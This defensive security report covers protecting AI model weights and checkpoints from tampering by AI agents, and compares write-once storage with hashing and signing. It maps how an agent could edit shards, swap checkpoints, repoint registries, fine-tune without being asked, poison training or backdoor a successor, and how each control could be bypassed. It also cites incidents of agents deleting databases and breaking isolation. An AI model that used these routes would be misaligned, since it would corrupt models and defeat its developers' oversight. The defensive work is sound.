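# Protecting AI model weights and checkpoints from tampering by AI agents

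## How model weights are stored and how an agent could change them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, writing files or starting training jobs. AI companies now have agents working on the systems that train, store and serve model weights. These agents may be able to alter a model without anyone noticing, either during training or once people are using it.

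Agents already do much of this work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the team behind that coding model used early versions of it to debug its own training and manage its own deployment. At launch, the model was resizing the clusters of GPUs (the chips that run it) as traffic surged. In July 2026, during an internal security test with some safeguards off, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation and compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a large public host of model weights. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper on planting hidden behaviour in the weights of agents, cites that incident and argues that developers face a related danger from insiders with write access to weights before release.

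### Theft and tampering

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (keeping information secret) from integrity (keeping it unaltered). Most work on securing model weights has focused on confidentiality. The research institute RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, found no equivalent for protecting them from tampering.

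The controls that Anthropic listed in its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview also address theft more than tampering. Limits on outgoing bandwidth make copying out several terabytes of weights slow and conspicuous, and rules on cloud storage stop anyone from writing weights outside the company's perimeter. Neither would stop an agent that stays inside the perimeter and changes a few kilobytes of a file. Another control on the list does bear on tampering: a second employee must approve requests for access to the weights. But this approval covers only access, so whoever gets it can then make changes that no second person has reviewed.

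Anthropic also left "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of these protections, and defined them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access. An agent that maintains a training cluster would fit this definition, although Anthropic presumably had people in mind.

### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Training jobs save checkpoints because large clusters fail often. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, used data from a Meta training run on 16,000 chips that had 419 failures in 54 days. It calculated that a cluster of that size should save a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes, or 155 times a day, to keep the work lost in each failure to about 5%.

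To restart, a training job needs the weights, the optimizer state, the state of the random-number generator and metadata, according to SNIA (2026), a storage industry association. The optimizer is the part of the training program that turns measured errors into a small change to each weight. The usual kind, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, and training programs often add a more precise copy of the weight. Each of these takes four bytes, compared with two for the working copy of the weight, so with all three the optimizer state is about six times as large as the weights. This is consistent with the MLCommons figures for a model with 8 billion weights, whose checkpoint takes up 105 GB, including 90 GB of optimizer state.

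The optimizer state affects how the next training steps update the weights. An agent that edits only the running averages can therefore change the model that the resumed run produces without changing any weight in the checkpoint.

A large checkpoint also consists of many files. No single GPU can hold a large model in training, so the training program splits the weights and optimizer state into pieces called shards, and each process writes its own. In *DataStates-LLM*, Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026) counted 156 files, 140 of them holding weights, for a 7-billion-weight model spread over eight GPUs. Checking whether such a model is intact requires accounting for every file. This is the purpose of a manifest, which lists all the model's files, each with its hash (a short fingerprint, explained below).

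### From the training job to GPU memory

The 8-billion-weight model from the MLCommons benchmark can serve as an example. Companies arrange their systems differently, but the stages are much the same.

During training, the weights sit in GPU memory. The training program runs a batch of data through the model, works out the errors, then updates the weights. Maurya and colleagues point out that the weights and optimizer state change only in that last step, so they stay fixed for most of the cycle. Because the training program writes the weights, anyone who controls its code, settings or data controls what it writes. So does anyone who can run commands on the same machines with enough privileges.

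Every few minutes the job saves its 105 GB to the checkpoint store. This is usually a parallel file system, which many machines can write to at once. Object storage, which cloud companies sell, is becoming more common. StorageReview, a trade publication, reported that about a sixth of the entries in version 3.0 of the MLCommons storage benchmark used it. Many processes need write access to the store. Eight processes save shards of the 8-billion-weight model, and 512 save shards of the benchmark's 405-billion-weight model. Storage administrators can also write to the store, as can the scripts that delete old checkpoints to make room. An agent that monitors the training run will often work under the same account as the run.

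When training ends, someone picks a checkpoint and exports it. The export script drops the optimizer state, leaving about 15 GB of weights, and may convert them to a more compact number format for serving. The exported files have different bytes from the checkpoint, so a fingerprint taken during training can't be used to verify them. Anyone who can edit the export script, including an AI agent, can change the model at this point.

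The exported files then get an entry in the model registry, the catalogue that records which stored version of a model to use where. An entry is tiny compared with the model and contains a name, a version, a location and perhaps a label such as "production". Release engineers and automated release pipelines write these entries, and an agent that manages deployment may also write them.

Finally, a server looks up the entry, copies the files to its own disk and loads the weights into GPU memory, where it uses them to answer requests. Deployment tools and machine administrators can write to the disk. The serving program, and any other process with its privileges, can write to the memory. Some serving programs accept new weights while they run. Reinforcement learning relies on this feature because the model keeps changing as it generates its own training data.

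### The ways in

The most direct way to change a model's weights is to overwrite a stored file. An agent with write permission on the checkpoint store can open a shard and change some of the numbers without any training, which is called a direct weight edit. Banerjee and Aarne rank this as a low-priority threat because it is easy to spot. Weights set to zero show up as zeros in the file, and adding random noise makes the model's error jump above the values logged for earlier checkpoints. In a separate essay, Banerjee adds that developers in a hurry may well have the logs and never look at them.

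Both of those examples, however, are crude edits that damage a model. *Lazare, veni foras* describes a more careful edit that reprograms dormant neurons so that the model misbehaves only when a trigger appears. Without a clean copy for comparison, a detector that an AI agent built for the paper caught 91.4% of the edited test checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If those rates carried over to a run that saves 155 checkpoints a day, the detector would raise about 15 false alarms daily and still miss one edited checkpoint in twelve. So inspecting the weights alone is not enough to tell whether someone has edited them.

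An agent could also replace the checkpoint with one trained elsewhere to behave badly. Banerjee and Aarne consider attacks on the weights themselves less worrying than attacks on training data, but they make an exception for this "model swap". It makes every precaution taken with the training data irrelevant, because the model those precautions protected is no longer running.

An agent can achieve a similar result with much less effort by repointing the registry. It edits one entry so that the production label refers to an older or experimental version, leaving all the weight files unchanged. The agent could use an early checkpoint from the company's own training run, saved before safety training, so no one would have to build a malicious model.

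An agent with access to the weights, training tools and a deployment path can also fine-tune a model without being asked to. Fine-tuning, which engineers do routinely, is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of new examples. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes an experiment in which an agent asked to fix an application's wrong answers retrained and replaced the model that both it and the application used. This doesn't look like an attack, because each command is one that an engineer might run in ordinary work.

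A process with sufficient privileges on a server can modify the weights in GPU memory without changing the files on disk. The edit lasts until the server next loads the model from disk, after which the agent would have to repeat it.

The remaining route is to alter what goes into training. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists several targets for a rogue internal model: synthetic training data, reinforcement learning environments, evaluations, training code, and the AI systems that grade the results. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main danger overall. Code, at least, has established defences. At Anthropic, people review changes before they enter the shared codebases, which contain the large majority of the nontrivial code for model development. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for mismatches between their stated purpose and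 their actual effect. Only some research code goes through this review. A command that an agent types directly into a training machine would not go through it either, because it is not a code change.

### Silent changes, and which model they harm

In this report, a change is silent if nobody responsible for the model learns of it in time to keep the altered model out of use. A change can be silent even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. For example, the agent might record its fine-tune truthfully in a log that no one opens.

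The harm depends a good deal on which model the agent changed. If it changed the production model, the one serving users or other agents, the effects begin as soon as the altered weights load. The developer can repair this fairly simply by reloading a good copy, if one survives, and reviewing what the altered model did in the meantime. A change to a successor model, one that the agent helps to train or that will replace the model running the agent, may not show for months. Training meanwhile continues from the altered weights, so a developer who finds the change has to discard all the training since the last good checkpoint.

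A misaligned agent, one with goals its developers did not intend, would have an obvious reason to prefer its successor as a target. Banerjee and Aarne describe an agent that tampers with the next model's training so that its own goals carry over. They thought that current models probably lacked the ability to do this but would soon acquire it. The break-in at Hugging Face casts doubt on their view that current models lacked the ability, at least in terms of technical skill, but it is not evidence about whether any agent wants to shape its successor.

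### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The standard function SHA-256 takes a file of any length and returns 256 bits, which people write as 64 characters. Take a file that contains only the character 0. A computer stores it as the bits 00110000. Flip the last bit and the file contains the character 1. The two hashes are:

```
0   5feceb66ffc86f38d952786c6d696c79c2dbc239dd4e91b46729d73a27fb57e9
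1   6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b
```

Any change to a 15 GB file of weights, large or small, also produces a completely different hash. Suppose one weight is 0.5, stored in the common 16-bit format bfloat16. Flipping its lowest bit turns it into about 0.504, which will hardly ever matter. Flipping its highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which will probably wreck the model. Comparing hashes therefore shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change is important.

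A developer records the hash of an approved file as the reference hash and compares the hashes of later copies against it. This detects tampering only if nobody can make an altered file that matches the reference hash. Second-preimage resistance means that, given one file, nobody can in practice find a different file with the same hash. For SHA-256, finding one by guessing would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Collision resistance is a stronger requirement, which means that nobody can in practice find any two different files with the same hash, even when free to choose both. Finding such a pair by guessing would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is still infeasible.

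An intruder who wants to replace someone else's checkpoint without changing its hash has to defeat second-preimage resistance, the property that makes it hard to find another file with the same hash as a given one. An agent that produces the checkpoint itself has an easier task because it can choose both files. If the hash function is weak, the agent could prepare a harmless version and a harmful one that share a hash, submit the harmless one for approval and switch them later. Researchers have produced such pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so neither is suitable for verifying weights.

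Hashes also offer little protection if the reference hash is stored in a text file next to the weights, because an agent that can overwrite the weights can overwrite the hash as well. Digital signatures address this. The signer hashes the file and uses a private key to produce a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. An agent without the private key can alter the file and compute a new hash, but it cannot produce a valid signature for the altered file.

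Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose to sign, with existing tools, a set of claims about how a model was made, and to tie those claims to the hash of the file and not to its name. A different file under the same name would then fail the check. They also concede that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off, can sit in a file that passes. Comparing a file with its reference hash catches some of the routes described above and misses others:

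| What the agent did | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Overwrote a stored file | Mismatch |
| Swapped in another checkpoint | Mismatch, unless the agent also replaced the reference hash |
| Repointed the registry | Match, if the other version has its own reference hash |
| Ran an unrequested fine-tune | No reference hash exists for the new file, unless the agent can record one |
| Edited weights in GPU memory | Match, because the file on disk is unchanged |
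| Altered training data or code | Match, because the altered run produced the approved file |

### Preventing a change and detecting one

A hash comparison detects a change to a file only after it happens, and it helps only if someone runs the comparison and acts on the result. To prevent the change, the write itself has to fail, either because the storage system refuses it or because the agent's account lacks permission. Prevention has to cover every account that can write to the files. For the checkpoint store alone, that includes the accounts used by the training job, the administrators and the clean-up scripts, and a single forgotten account with too many permissions could let an agent change a checkpoint.

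How useful a check is depends on when it runs. Banerjee recommends regularly comparing the weights with a reference hash during deployment, which would limit how long an altered model runs but would not keep it from starting. Tan and colleagues propose an earlier check, at a gate that would allow, block or quarantine every model before training or deployment. An altered file caught there would still exist, but it would not be used. They have a plan for testing the gate, but there are no measurements yet of how often it would stop a bad model or hold up a good one. A developer who detects tampering also needs an unaltered checkpoint to restore, and an agent that can alter the current checkpoint may also be able to delete the older ones.

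One proposal is to keep checkpoints in write-once storage, which accepts new files but refuses to change or delete existing ones for a set period, so an agent cannot overwrite them. Another is for developers to hash and sign every checkpoint and refuse to load any file that fails the check. Supporters of provenance records, which are signed statements of how and by whom a checkpoint was made, argue that developers need to know a file's whole history as well as whether it is intact. An objection to all three proposals is that a file can be unaltered, signed and fully documented but still contain a bad model, because the model was corrupted during training.

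## The case for storage that agents cannot overwrite

Storage that an agent cannot overwrite prevents tampering however well the agent can hide its changes, because the storage service rejects the write without examining its content. This is the main argument for preventing changes instead of looking for them afterwards. Inspection gets harder as agents improve, because a more capable agent can make its edits look more like ordinary training. The detector in *Lazare, veni foras* already missed about one edited checkpoint in twelve.

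Prevention also preserves the intact copies that recovery depends on. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The backups were on the same volume (a virtual disk) as the live data, one request could erase the volume without confirmation, and the agent had an access token with broad permissions.

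Another agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a course platform. The platform's owner responded by adding backups in more places, daily restore tests and deletion protection, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. None of these measures changed the agent. Both cases were accidents with databases, but a checkpoint store that gave agents the same permissions would be just as exposed.

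Official advice also supports this approach. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies released joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026; CISA, 2026). It recommends having a way to return a system to known-good behaviour, using isolation to deny agents write access to logs, and barring agents from changing their own privileges. The last recommendation matters most for weights, since a write ban gives little protection if the agent can lift it.

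### Ways to protect a stored file

Before a machine can use files on a disk or file server, it has to mount them as a folder. If an administrator mounts them read-only, the operating system rejects every write to that folder. This suits a server that only needs to read a model. But anyone with root (full administrator) privileges on the machine can mount the files again with writing allowed. The protection is stronger if the file server also refuses writes from that machine, because root on one machine gives no control over the other.

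Linux also has an immutable flag for single files:

```
chattr +i shard-0001.bin    # turns the flag on
chattr -i shard-0001.bin    # turns it off again
```

While the flag is on, even root can't change, rename or delete the file, but root can turn the flag off. The flag therefore protects well against accidents and agents with ordinary privileges but poorly against an agent that has gained root, and OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that they could break out of their isolation.

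Object storage keeps files, called objects, in containers called buckets. It runs on the provider's machines, so an agent's root access to a training server doesn't extend to the storage. The agent can only send requests, which the service accepts or refuses according to the account's permissions. Many services offer versioning, which keeps the old version of a file when a new one is uploaded under the same name. With versioning on, an ordinary deletion only adds a "delete marker" that hides the file, but an account with permission to delete individual versions can still erase them for good.

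Write-once storage closes that gap by adding a retention period, during which the service blocks attempts to delete or overwrite a version. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for S3, Amazon's storage service. One of them, governance mode, lets accounts with a special permission override the lock. Amazon's web console sends the override automatically, so an administrator with that permission can delete a protected file in the console without an extra step. Governance mode therefore relies on the people and agents who can bypass the lock not to misuse that permission.

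In compliance mode, nobody can override the lock, not even the root user of the company's AWS account. Administrators can extend the retention period but not shorten it, and the only way to delete the file early is to delete the whole account. Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock* describes a similar lock on a whole bucket. Google also blocks deletion of the project that contains the bucket, but the project's owners can remove that block. Microsoft's equivalent is a "locked" policy. According to Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*, the service will not delete a storage account while a container in it has such a policy. New policies start unlocked so that customers can test them, and Microsoft advises locking them, typically within 24 hours.

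| Protection | Effect | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mount | Rejects writes through that mount | Root on the machine, unless the file server also refuses writes |
| Immutable flag | Rejects changes, renaming and deletion | Root on the machine |
| Versioning | Keeps the old version when someone uploads a new one | Anyone who can delete versions |
| Governance mode | Rejects deletion or overwriting of a version | Accounts with the bypass permission |
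| Compliance mode | Rejects deletion or overwriting of a version | Nobody until the period ends, short of deleting the account |

Compliance mode is also a mature technology. Providers built it largely for financial firms, whose regulators require them to keep records they can't alter. A broker with something to hide has administrator access and a motive to use it, much like a misaligned agent with a privileged account. The drawback is that a company that locks the wrong files for ten years has to pay to store them until the lock expires.

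### Adding checkpoints without replacing them

A training job needs storage that accepts writes, because it saves checkpoints throughout the run. But it rarely has a reason to change an old checkpoint, so a developer can let it add files without letting it replace them. AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* describes an upload condition, `If-None-Match`, which lets an upload succeed only if no file already has that name. The bucket's owner can make this condition compulsory, as AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets* explains. The job can then create `run7/step-120000/shard-0001` but can't replace it. Making the condition compulsory also blocks all requests to copy existing files into the protected part of the bucket, so programs have to upload them again.

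The developer also has to withhold delete permission from the agent. On the S3-compatible service of OVHcloud, a European cloud company, a file hidden by a delete marker counts as absent. An agent could therefore delete a checkpoint and upload a different one under the same name without breaking the rule. The original would survive as an older version, but a program that requested the file by name would get the replacement.

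Microsoft's container-level locks need no extra rule to allow new files while blocking changes that overwrite existing ones. If the storage account organises its files into true folders, the locks also prevent files from being renamed or moved. That would break training programs that save a file under a temporary name and rename it when the save finishes.

A bigger obstacle is that most clusters save checkpoints to a parallel file system, whereas these locks are a feature of object storage, and the two can be hard to combine. VAST Data, which makes storage systems for large clusters, doesn't allow object locking on buckets that are also accessible through file-sharing protocols such as NFS. Microsoft's locks don't work on accounts that have NFS 3.0 enabled. A developer will therefore often need both a fast store that the job writes to and a locked store that holds copies.

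Training systems may already have this structure for other reasons. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to help training recover quickly from hardware failures. The system keeps small, frequent updates in the training machines' memory and copies full checkpoints to remote storage less often, in the background. It erases the copies in memory only after the full checkpoint has reached remote storage. A developer could lock that remote storage against overwriting without pausing training.

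The developer then needs to seal each checkpoint, which means making it permanent once it is complete. This could work as follows:

1. The job writes each shard to the fast store, under a name that includes the run and the step number.
2. After every process has finished, the job writes a manifest.
3. A separate copying service, whose account the agent can't use, confirms that all the listed files are present and uploads them to the locked bucket.
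4. The bucket locks each file on arrival for a period the developer chose in advance.
5. The service adds a final record that marks the checkpoint as complete, and training restarts only from checkpoints that have one.

Waiting to lock the files until the full set is saved matters because an incomplete checkpoint may be useless. If the bucket locked each file as the job produced it, a crash during a save would leave a partial checkpoint that nobody could delete until its retention period ended.

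The weak point is the time between the first step and the fourth. An agent working under the job's account could edit a shard in the fast store before the copying service reads it, and the locked bucket would then preserve the edited version. Copying sooner shortens this period but doesn't eliminate it.

The permission to set retention periods also needs care. On AWS, a period attached to an individual upload overrides the bucket's default. An agent with that permission could lock a new checkpoint for one day instead of 30 and delete it the day after. It could also lock files for decades, and the company would have to pay to store them. AWS lets bucket owners set a minimum and a maximum period, which would prevent both.

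### What it costs to keep the copies

The main practical objection is the amount of storage. Han and colleagues put a full checkpoint, with its optimizer state, at 14 bytes per parameter (another word for a weight), and *LLMTailor* (2026) gives a matching figure. For a model with a trillion parameters, saved every hour and kept for 30 days:

```
1 trillion parameters × 14 bytes  =  14 TB per checkpoint
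14 TB × 24 hours × 30 days        =  10,080 TB, or about 10 PB
```

At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storing 10 PB costs about $200,000 a month. Microsoft charges nothing extra per gigabyte for immutable storage. Renting 16,000 GPUs at an assumed two dollars per GPU-hour costs about $23 million a month, so the archive would add less than 1% to that cost. The copying rate is also manageable, at 14 TB an hour, or about 3.9 GB per second.

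Sealing more often soon becomes expensive. Sealing all 155 daily checkpoints in the MLCommons calculation would fill 65 PB in 30 days. Banerjee and Aarne consider keeping a snapshot of every training step so that auditors could trace the model's whole history, but they expect major storage bottlenecks. With ten-second steps and 14 TB snapshots, this would require about 121 PB a day. Hourly sealing is a reasonable compromise, since most of the 155 daily checkpoints exist only for crash recovery.

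Smaller checkpoints would help. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes storing Adam's two averages in 4 bytes or even 2, instead of 8. If the saved checkpoint used the same formats, it would shrink from 14 TB to 10 TB or 8 TB. *BitSnap* (2025) compresses the model by a factor of 16 and the optimizer state by a factor of 2, which would bring the checkpoint down to about 6 TB. The compression relies partly on rounding, so a run resumed from a compressed checkpoint may not exactly match the original.

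Thinning saves more. The developer keeps all recent checkpoints but only some of the older ones. One possible schedule for a six-month run is:

| Age of checkpoint | Kept | Number | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 days | Every hour | 48 | 672 TB |
| 2 to 30 days | One a day | 28 | 392 TB |
| 30 days to 6 months | One a week | 22 | 308 TB |
| Total | | 98 | 1,372 TB |

The thinned schedule takes about a seventh of the space of the 30-day hourly archive and covers a period six times as long. If the developer keeps only the last 30 days of checkpoints and an agent's tampering with a run goes unnoticed for 31 days, no clean copy will remain. With the thinned schedule, the developer would still have a clean copy from the week before the tampering, although returning to a weekly checkpoint may mean repeating up to a week of sound training.

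Checkpoints can be thinned out only after their locks expire, because nobody can shorten a retention period later. The copying service can set each checkpoint's period when it uploads it, for example two days for most, 30 days for one each day and six months for one each week. Google Cloud's automatic deletion rules don't delete a checkpoint until its period ends. Setting the full period at upload is safer than giving every checkpoint a short lock and extending the locks on important ones later, because an agent could block the extensions and let the clean copies expire.

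### Going back to an intact copy

Reloading the last good release of a production model should be quick, because a trillion-parameter model takes up only about 2 TB without its optimizer state. Recovering a training run is more expensive. Repeating ten days of training on the 16,000 GPUs above would cost about $7.7 million. Without a clean checkpoint, the developer would have to restart the whole run.

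The lock guarantees that a file hasn't changed since the service sealed it. It can't show whether the file had already been tampered with, so the developer has to work out when the tampering began. If the evidence is unclear, the safe choice is to restore an older checkpoint, which is another reason to keep a few very old ones.

Companies usually encrypt stored weights, so an agent could make a file unreadable without changing the file, by destroying its encryption key. Google Cloud blocks the destruction of keys from its own key service while they protect unexpired files in a locked bucket. A company that keeps its keys elsewhere needs an equivalent rule. Regular restore tests, such as the daily ones that DataTalks.Club adopted, would reveal a missing key or file before an emergency.

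### When the registry points to the wrong file

The best objection to write-once storage is that servers can load a bad file even if the good one is intact. AWS states that a lock on one version does not stop anyone from adding a new version or a delete marker. An agent with permission to upload could therefore add a malicious file under the same name, and a server that requests the file by name would load it because it is the newest version. Google Cloud's locks also allow this on buckets with versioning.

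Refusing uploads under existing names removes this route but leaves a simpler one. The agent can add a malicious model under a new name and edit the registry entry to point to it. Training jobs have a similar weakness. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, records the name of the newest checkpoint in a text file called `latest`, which a restarted job reads to find where to resume. An agent can make the job resume from a different checkpoint by editing a few characters of this file.

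The company can protect the registry entry too. It can't permanently lock a "production" label, because the label has to change with every release, but it can replace the label with numbered, write-once release records and have servers use the one with the highest number. Nobody can then rewrite release 41, but the company still has to control who can add release 42. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each production deployment, and that someone independently verify that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint. If only a release service can add records, and only after those approvals, an agent with access to the weights can't redirect the servers.

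The training job saves too often for people to approve each change to its `latest` file. Instead, the job can ignore the file and resume from the newest checkpoint that the copying service has marked as complete. The agent would then need access to the copying service's account to redirect the run.

### Naming models by hash

Release records are more useful if they identify the model by its hash instead of an ordinary name:

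```
by name:   assistant/production
by hash:   sha256:6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f57...
```

The file behind a name can change, so the developer refers to it by its hash, which in practice only one file can match. For a model made of many files, the developer uses the hash of the manifest that lists their hashes, so 64 characters identify the whole model. A server that receives this reference downloads the files, computes their hashes and refuses to load them if any differ. An agent can still add malicious files, but none of them will match the reference.

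Write-once storage doesn't remove the need to protect the release record. An agent that can edit the record can replace the approved hash with the valid hash of any stored checkpoint, including one from before safety training. Write-once storage makes this risk somewhat worse, because old models accumulate in the archive and nobody can delete them. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping approved releases in a separate bucket and giving production servers no permission to read the training archive. To deploy an old checkpoint, an agent would then have to edit the release record and also get the checkpoint into the release bucket, which only the release service can write to.

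## The case for hashing and signing every checkpoint

A lock on a storage bucket protects only the copies in that bucket. Once a server has downloaded the weights, an agent with access to its disk can edit them. A signed hash can travel with the file, so anyone who knows the signer's public key can check whether any copy has been changed. Signing also works on the parallel file systems that most training clusters use, where locks are often unavailable.

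The main supporters of signing are Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. They argue that companies should treat models like released software. Phones already reject system updates that lack the maker's signature, but many programs load any model files they find in a folder.

### From PoisonGPT to a signing standard

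In July 2023 the French start-up Mithril Security published a demonstration called PoisonGPT. The company's researchers directly edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The model still answered other questions normally. The researchers then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", missing one letter of the group's real name.

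In October 2023 Google proposed signing models to counter such attacks. It argued that tampering with a model is as serious as putting malware into ordinary software, and that inspecting a model isn't enough to tell whether someone has planted a bad behaviour. With signatures, a tampered model would either fail the check or be traceable to the attacker. PoisonGPT shows why the signer's identity matters. Mithril could have put a valid signature on the edited model with its own key, so users would have caught the swap only if they had required EleutherAI's signature.

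OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing tool, model-signing, on 4 April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) pointed out in the announcement, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it, and that nothing on a public model hub shows whether an upload matches what came out of training. In June the project published its file format as a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so that different tools can read the same signatures.

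NVIDIA, an early adopter of the format, has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, which doesn't report how many customers check the signatures. IBM signs models in its Granite family. Kaggle, Google's model hub, has prototyped signing models automatically when people upload them, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) labels the signing tool as alpha software, and that version, released in October 2025, was still the latest in May 2026.

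These companies sign finished models that other people download. The reason to also sign every checkpoint during a training run is the risk from insiders. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for sabotaging its internal models. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites that case and concludes that companies should ideally verify a model before each use. An AI agent working on a training cluster has much the same access as that intern.

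### How signing works

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers all of a model's files with one signature. The process has four steps:

1. **Hash.** The tool computes a hash of each file in the model's folder. It can split very large files into pieces and hash each piece.
2. **Build the manifest.** The tool lists the path of each file next to its hash. It writes the list in a standard layout, because the same list in a different layout would have a different hash.
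3. **Sign.** The tool signs the manifest with a private key. It saves the manifest, the signature and the signer's public key or certificate in a separate file, and leaves the model files as they were.
4. **Verify.** Before loading the model, the server checks the signature and who made it. It then hashes the files on its disk and compares the results with the manifest. The model passes only if everything matches.

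With a simple pair of keys, the commands to sign and verify a checkpoint are:

```
model_signing sign key run7/step-120000 \
    --private_key key.priv --signature model.sig

model_signing verify key run7/step-120000 \
    --public_key key.pub --signature model.sig
```

The second command takes the public key from a separate file, `key.pub`, even though the signature file may contain a copy. Otherwise, an agent could alter the model, sign it with its own key and put the matching public key in the signature file, and the server would accept the altered model.

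Signing each file separately would be simpler but less safe. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that people could then mix signed files that don't belong together. For example, an agent could take half the shards from the approved release and half from a checkpoint saved before safety training. Every file would have a valid signature, even though nobody had approved the combination. Signing the whole manifest prevents this.

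### An example with three shards

Suppose a model has three shards, which contain only the letters a, b and c. After the developer signs the manifest, an agent changes the first shard to d, deletes the third and adds a fourth that contains e. The check gives these results:

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the file on disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shard-1` | `ca978112...` | `18ac3e73...` | Altered |
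| `shard-2` | `3e23e816...` | `3e23e816...` | Match |
| `shard-3` | `2e7d2c03...` | No file | Missing |
| `shard-4` | Not listed | `3f79bb7b...` | Extra |

The model fails verification, and the server should refuse to load any of it, including the intact second shard. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting one small configuration file from a Granite model made verification fail.

The agent could try to hide its changes by editing the manifest to match the new files, but the signature would then no longer match the manifest. The manifest also ties each hash to a path, so renaming `shard-4` to `shard-3` would produce a mismatch, and swapping the names of two intact shards would produce two.

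An agent could bypass the signature check by deleting the signature file if the server accepts unsigned models, so the server has to reject them. The agent could also replace the whole folder with an older model and its valid signature. The release record prevents this if it identifies the model by the hash of its manifest, which CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) calls a "root hash".

A program that checks only the files listed in the manifest would find the altered shard and the missing one but would miss the extra file, `shard-4`. That file may do harm, because some programs load every file whose name fits a pattern, and files in some model formats can run code when opened. The OpenSSF tool compares the full contents of the folder, except for paths it is told to ignore. By default it ignores files belonging to git, a version-control system, and users can add other paths. An agent that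 can edit the verification command could therefore add its own file to the ignored paths.

### Choosing a key

The format works with several kinds of keys. The simplest is a bare key pair, but everyone who checks a model needs a reliable way to learn which public key belongs to the developer. A certificate solves this problem. It is a statement, signed by an authority the checker already trusts, that a key belongs to a particular person or organisation. Large companies often run their own certificate authority. The tool also supports hardware devices that hold the private key and do the signing themselves, which makes the key much harder to steal.

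Developers who keep a private key for years have to protect it all that time. Sigstore, a free signing service that OpenSSF hosts, avoids this by using a new key for each signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for models. It works as follows:

1. The signing program proves its identity through a provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub. The identity can belong to a person or to an automated pipeline.
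2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the new key to that identity. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the manifest. Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.
4. The log returns a proof that it contains the entry, and the program stores this proof with the signature.

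People can still verify the model years later, because the log entry shows that it was signed while the certificate was valid. They specify the identity they expect, such as the company's release pipeline, and no longer need to track its keys.

The log also helps expose misuse. If an insider signs a bad model in the company's name, the signature appears in the public log, but someone has to look for it. Sigstore advises signers to watch for unexpected uses of their identity, and it was still developing a tool for this in late 2025.

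The public log contains hashes and no weights, but hourly entries would let outsiders follow the progress of a training run. A company can avoid this by running a private copy of Sigstore, but it would then also have to protect the log from its own agents.

Short-lived keys do little against an agent that works under the pipeline's account, because the agent can request a certificate just as the pipeline does. Signing should therefore run under an account that the agent can't use. The service that copies checkpoints into locked storage would be a natural place for it.

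### When to sign and when to check

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after it is created, because an insider could tamper with it between training and publication. NVIDIA signs just before publication, after optimising and packaging the model. If an agent altered the model during packaging, the altered version would get NVIDIA's valid signature. CoSAI suggests signing at each of these points.

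The two signatures would rarely cover identical files, since exporting a model for release changes its bytes. CoSAI wants a new signature each time a model is fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise changed. Linking the resulting versions requires signed provenance records.

In a training run, the best time to hash a shard is before it leaves the memory of the process that saves it. If an agent then edits the shard in the fast store, the copying service will find that the file no longer matches its hash. This protects the checkpoint from the time it is saved until it is locked, but only if the hashes reach the copying service by a route the agent can't tamper with and the agent hasn't altered the training program.

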